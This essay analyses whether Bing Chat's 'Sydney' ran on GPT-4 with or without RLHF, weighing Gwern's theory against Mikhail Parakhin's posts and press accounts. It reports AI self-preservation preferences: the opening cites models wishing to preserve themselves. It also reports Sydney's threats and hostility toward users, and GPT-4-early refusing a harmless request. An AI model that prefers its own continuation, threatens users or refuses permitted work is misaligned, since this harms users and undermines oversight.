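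Gwern's theory did not fully answer Hubinger's worry. In the Anthropic paper that Hubinger cited as evidence, models with 22 and 52 billion parameters expressed a wish to preserve themselves about 60 per cent of the time before any RLHF. Smaller models stayed close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from a model with no preference. Gwern thought a much larger model might start out with an even stronger tendency, which could explain why Sydney was so vindictive towards people who tried to hack it. Larger models might therefore need more correction, even if RLHF can correct them.

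Two days after Gwern's theory appeared, Willison recommended it to his readers in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and said it matched some of his own suspicions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also relied on it in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He wrote that Bing Chat was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before rather than developing goals of its own. His best guess, in line with Gwern's, was that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, a problem that might be easy to fix. He was more disturbed that nobody could clearly explain the behaviour. He stressed that he had no inside information and had not used Bing Chat, so his agreement is not independent support for the theory.

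Other people used it as evidence in an argument about the value of RLHF. Paul Christiano had helped develop the method at OpenAI, and critics in the AI safety community said such work sped up the industry by making chatbots easier to sell. Christiano (2023) replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two weeks before Bing Chat opened, that RLHF had so far mattered little to profits because imitation learning worked nearly as well. In the comments he added that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought good examples would be much harder to produce, especially for teaching a chatbot what not to say.

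After Sydney appeared, Habryka called it additional data for the discussion. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product Habryka considered "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave failures far worse than ChatGPT's.

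Christiano's claim was about *good* dialogues, so Sydney was not a fair test of it. On Gwern's account, Microsoft had used whatever data it had available, and Habryka conceded that poor data might explain the whole problem. Sydney's search engine also showed it articles about its own misbehaviour, and users were trying hard to provoke it. Moreover, Gwern had inferred the missing RLHF partly from Sydney's bad behaviour, so Habryka could not safely use Sydney to show that missing RLHF causes bad behaviour. He needed evidence about the training from outside the conversations.

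## What did Parakhin's remarks settle about the model and its training?

While Gwern was collecting Parakhin's posts, an anonymous contact told him that Sydney was not a GPT-4 after all. This was hard to reconcile with Parakhin's statement that the current version ran on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date", because OpenAI was rumoured to have already finished GPT-4. Another LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that OpenAI had a model called GPT-4 internally, and could not see what Parakhin's phrase meant if it referred to a different model. Gwern suspected that someone was misleading people or had misunderstood something.

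Parakhin also confirmed that the model could not look at images. GPT-4 was rumoured to have this ability, so Gwern counted the remark against his theory, though he noted that Microsoft might have turned the ability off. He decided it was probably best to assume that Sydney ran on a version of GPT-3 with a lot of extra training. He didn't think the difference mattered much, but it weakened his case that Sydney lacked RLHF. OpenAI had already used RLHF on models of the GPT-3 family, including ChatGPT, so a newer GPT-3 was more likely to have been trained with it.

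The missing images made little difference. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives separate exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision, and they are close. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 scored 163 with vision and 161 without, and on the bar exam both versions scored 298 out of 400.

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft said it was "happy to confirm" that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, "which we've customized for search", according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that anyone who had used the preview in the last five weeks had already experienced an early version of the model, as GeekWire reported the same day. The preview had opened exactly five weeks earlier, on 7 February, so his statement covers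 the conversations that made Sydney famous. This means that the anonymous tip was wrong and that Parakhin's phrase had been literally true.

### How early was the "early version"?

Gwern doubted that Microsoft had the same GPT-4 that OpenAI was now advertising. He proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot, a copy of the network saved partway through training, perhaps before any RLHF. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, which left little of the summer for Microsoft to receive it and be impressed. Sydney had also seemed less clever than the published test results would suggest. OpenAI was charging developers 3 cents per thousand tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and 6 cents per thousand that it wrote. A reply based on 4,000 tokens of conversation and search results would therefore cost 12 cents before the model had written anything, a lot for a free search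 engine.

None of these reasons is strong. August is part of the summer, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 that month, so Microsoft could have received a fully trained base model then. The prices were what OpenAI charged its customers, and Microsoft's cost of running the model may have been much lower. If Sydney was less capable, the cause may have been less assistant training rather than an unfinished base model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) compares a pre-release GPT-4 with the launch version on a pilot set of tasks that a model must complete on its own. The launch version completed a few more, possibly because of its additional fine-tuning. On multiple-choice exams, though, OpenAI found that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

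Microsoft may also have replaced the copy it first received. Mehdi wrote that Bing benefited as OpenAI updated GPT-4, and OpenAI could have sent newer versions before February. "Early version" could therefore mean anything from a half-trained network to a model with several months of assistant training. In its April 2023 document, Microsoft wrote only that it had worked with GPT-4 "for months" before the public release.

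Some of Sydney's answers may have come from a smaller model rather than GPT-4. When a user asked how Bing's model differed from the GPT models available to the public, Parakhin replied that Prometheus had to understand the internal syntax of Bing's search system and "fallback on the cheaper model as much as possible to save capacity". He did not name the cheaper model or explain how the system chose between the two. In August 2023 he said that Microsoft's version of this technology for other companies was expensive because it needed several model calls and search calls, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023).

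A brilliant answer still shows what the best model in the system could do, but a stupid one may have come from the cheaper model. This is another reason to discount Gwern's impression that Sydney was not very clever. The cheaper model might also explain some of Sydney's speed, which Gwern had linked to a sparse design. Microsoft would most likely have used the cheaper model for routine queries, so GPT-4 probably wrote the threats, which came up in long, strange arguments. Nobody outside Microsoft can check which model wrote a particular reply.

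### Parakhin's posts as evidence about training

Parakhin mentioned RLHF by name once in the posts that Gwern collected. Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* reports that at the end of February he announced a new version of Bing Chat that let users choose how opinionated the chatbot should be. The modes were Creative, Balanced and Precise. When asked what the switch changed, he answered on 1 March, in a post that OnMSFT also reproduced, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc."

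Gwern took this to mean that some of the models had only supervised fine-tuning and others had RLHF. He also inferred that RLHF might be new, since he saw no other reason for Parakhin to highlight it. The more natural reading is that each model had received both kinds of training, in different ways. Parakhin was explaining how the modes differed, not how Bing had changed since the launch. If the launch model already had RLHF, training variants with different reward models would have been an obvious way to create the modes, and Parakhin could have written the same sentence.

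If the launch model instead had no RLHF, models with it must have been in service by 1 March, 22 days after the preview opened. Gwern thought OpenAI could have shipped fixed models in that time, and he may have been right, because OpenAI was two weeks away from releasing its own GPT-4 with RLHF. But he had argued that RLHF was too slow and difficult for Microsoft to do in ten weeks, so on his reading OpenAI must have had a suitable model ready and agreed to provide it. The post proves that Bing was using RLHF by 1 March and makes it somewhat more likely that the launch model had some too.

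Gwern saw another sign that the model lacked RLHF in Parakhin's remark that his team could make Bing very creative or very factual, but that it was "super-hard to get both". Gwern thought the team was controlling the chatbot with something like temperature, a setting that determines how often a model picks less likely words. He called this a dumb safety measure that people use when they don't have RLHF. But when a user suggested letting people choose the temperature, Parakhin replied that the planned control was "not the temperature, exactly". His answer on 1 March referred to different models and prompts, which leaves little support for Gwern's inference.

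Parakhin's explanation for the hostile conversations looks like better evidence for Gwern. He blamed a "tagging issue", in which the model lost track of who had said what. Tags in the text of a conversation mark who wrote each part, and the model has to write the next part tagged as its own. After several rude or strange messages, Parakhin wrote, it "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying". A base model behaves this way, and a model with light supervised training could easily slip back into it. RLHF would not necessarily prevent this, however. It trains a model on what to write in the assistant's turns, and that training may not help when the model confuses those turns with the user's. Most people used Bing for only one to three turns, according to Parakhin, and his team had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations, so the model's training probably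 included few long arguments.

The tagging issue does not explain the best-known cases. "You have not been a good user" isn't something a user would say next, and Kevin Roose had not been declaring his love to the chatbot. In those conversations the model was still responding as the chatbot, but it responded badly.

Two less noticed replies from Parakhin are weak evidence against Gwern's view. When a user joked that the next step was a chatbot that broke itself, Parakhin answered that his team already tested Bing this way, but that the model was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". Gwern had taken Sarah Bird's description of what seems to be the same testing as a sign that Microsoft could produce thousands of examples of bad behaviour, but Parakhin's complaint was nearly the opposite. A base model isn't nice by default, so someone had trained this one to be pleasant,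 with or without RLHF.

In the other reply, Parakhin responded to a user who reported that, when asked for a joke, Bing suffered severe "mode collapse", meaning that its answers were all much alike. Parakhin agreed that this was a problem with the model itself and said his team could not fix it quickly. Researchers often associate mode collapse with RLHF. Supervised training can also cause it, but the jokes at least offset the varied poems that Gwern had offered as evidence against RLHF.

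Parakhin's remark about few-shot examples is even weaker evidence. He told a user named Andrej, apparently the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that the real prompt "would have some few-shots", unlike the leaked ones. A base model needs such examples more than a trained assistant does, so the remark fits a model with little fine-tuning. But Gwern himself observed that although any fine-tuning should make them mostly unnecessary, engineers might still add a few to patch problems between rounds of training. Microsoft could have done that whether or not the model had RLHF. The remark cast more doubt on the leaked prompts, which Gwern at first called fake and then, after another commenter objected, neither wholly fake nor complete. That commenter later extracted a sample conversation with a "Human A" from the running chatbot.

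Gwern also gave weight to Parakhin's silence. Parakhin followed people on Twitter who had shared Gwern's theory and regularly corrected false claims about Bing, yet he had not corrected this one. But an executive has good reasons not to discuss how a partner trained an unreleased model, whether the theory is right or wrong. Parakhin apparently also didn't correct Gwern for mistakenly going back to the view that the model was GPT-3.

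### Two press reports and OpenAI's comparison

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The newspaper's anonymous sources said OpenAI had pointed out the risks of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 "that hadn't been given more training", and had warned that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Gwern copied the relevant passages into his thread and called the report further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF.

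The newspaper's report of the warning is good evidence that Sydney had less training than OpenAI thought it needed. But the newspaper did not specify what kind of training was missing, and "more" suggests that the model had already had some. OpenAI worked on improving GPT-4 from August 2022 to March 2023, and a version from the middle of that period would fit the warning as well as one from the beginning. Sources close to OpenAI might also have wanted Microsoft to take the blame. The newspaper also reported that a few teams at Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, so Microsoft may have been less cut off from OpenAI's methods than Gwern originally assumed.

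Charles Duhigg gave a contrary account in *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI*, published in the *New Yorker* in December 2023. Gwern quoted it at length although it contradicted him. Duhigg wrote that Microsoft's responsible-AI staff were among the first people at the company to get GPT-4. When one tester asked the model to play a sexual predator grooming a child, it did so alarmingly well, and Bird ordered new safeguards. Microsoft then used RLHF, which Duhigg named and described. Hundreds of workers supplied the ratings by comparing answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4 hundreds of thousands of times.

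Gwern said he didn't know how to reconcile this with the *Journal*'s report or with Sydney's behaviour. He thought that either Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had blurred the order of events, and the RLHF really came after the February embarrassment, or Microsoft had done RLHF before the launch so incompetently that nobody noticed. He suspected the first, partly because he thought the article felt rushed. But according to NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage*, Duhigg was already finishing the article when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November. Gwern's chronology is still possible, since the passages he quoted give no date for the RLHF, and it would fit his reading of the 1 March post.

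A simpler way to reconcile the two reports is that Microsoft could have done some RLHF before the launch, aimed at dangerous requests like those its testers had found, while OpenAI thought the model needed more. Rating answers about bombs and birth control does little to teach a chatbot to concede when a user corrects it about the date. Duhigg also introduced RLHF as the technique Microsoft used "to fine-tune the bot", and Bird may have used the word just as broadly at the launch event.

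OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 versions shows that an early model could already have had a good deal of assistant training. OpenAI called a version "fine-tuned for instruction following" GPT-4-early, and one with further training in helpfulness and harmlessness GPT-4-launch. It left the base model out of the comparison because outside testers had found that model hard to work with. OpenAI did not specify whether GPT-4-early had received RLHF, which it had used along with supervised training to make earlier models follow instructions.

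GPT-4-early would explain how to make a bomb, which GPT-4-launch refused to do. But GPT-4-early refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, saying that smoking is harmful, while GPT-4-launch suggested discount shops. GPT-4-early was too compliant in the first case and too cautious in the second, but it was polite in both, so these faults differ from Sydney's. However, OpenAI chose the examples to illustrate particular problems, and each is a reply to a single message, so they don't show how the model would have behaved after fifteen turns of abuse. OpenAI also had several early versions and never said which one Bing used.

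Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told the *Atlantic* in 2023 that GPT-4 fresh from training "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, said it could suggest "crazy, manipulative things" to someone who asked how to get a date. Both descriptions fit Sydney, and Willner's is close to Microsoft's explanation that the model reflected the user's tone. They make it plausible that Sydney kept much of the raw model's character. That would be consistent with no RLHF, a little RLHF, or RLHF aimed at other problems.

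Gwern later added a note to his original comment saying that he had been right and that "a non-RLHFed GPT-4 has now been confirmed". Microsoft did confirm that the model was a GPT-4, but the evidence does not establish that it had no RLHF. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said so, the *Journal* wrote only of more training, and the *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft did use RLHF. Gwern's other notes are more careful. In one he wrote of "little or no RLHF", which the evidence supports fairly well if "little" includes RLHF that did not cover long, hostile conversations. After the *New Yorker* article, he accepted that his interpretation might be wrong.

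### The edgy personality

In his 2026 interview with Latent Space, Parakhin said almost nobody fully realised that Sydney's personality "wasn't by accident". He said his team had put a great deal of effort into shaping it, a habit he brought from Yandex, where he had worked on a digital assistant called Alice. They had learned from their experiments that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because this draws people in. He had not seen anyone try quite the same thing since.

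Parakhin's remarks favour the commenter's "dismissive" hypothesis that Microsoft deliberately gave the chatbot an unusual character and chose that character badly. They count against Gwern's guess that the personality came from old dialogues such as Xiaoice's, since the only earlier assistant Parakhin named was Alice.

The interview gives almost no evidence either way on whether Sydney was trained with RLHF. Parakhin did not explain how his team shaped the personality, and they could have used the system prompt, few-shot examples, supervised training, RLHF or all of them. Yandex launched Alice in 2017, before any company had built a commercial chatbot with RLHF, so he probably brought a taste for a certain character from there rather than that method. He was also speaking three years later, when people remembered Sydney with some affection and it was easier to take credit for it. He moved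 straight from the Turing-Megatron version to the personality work without saying which versions his team had shaped.

Parakhin's account allows that some of the personality was accidental, since he said only that it was "not fully" emergent. Nobody at Microsoft can have wanted the threats. The company had promised a chatbot that was "fun and factual", according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft tones down Bing's AI chatbot and gives it multiple personalities* (2023), and the hostility had surprised Parakhin. Microsoft also said the hostility arose mainly in long sessions, whereas an intended trait should have appeared in the first few turns, where nearly everyone would have seen it. The design may still have made the threats more likely, because a quarrel can escalate more easily with a chatbot that is meant to be slightly on edge.
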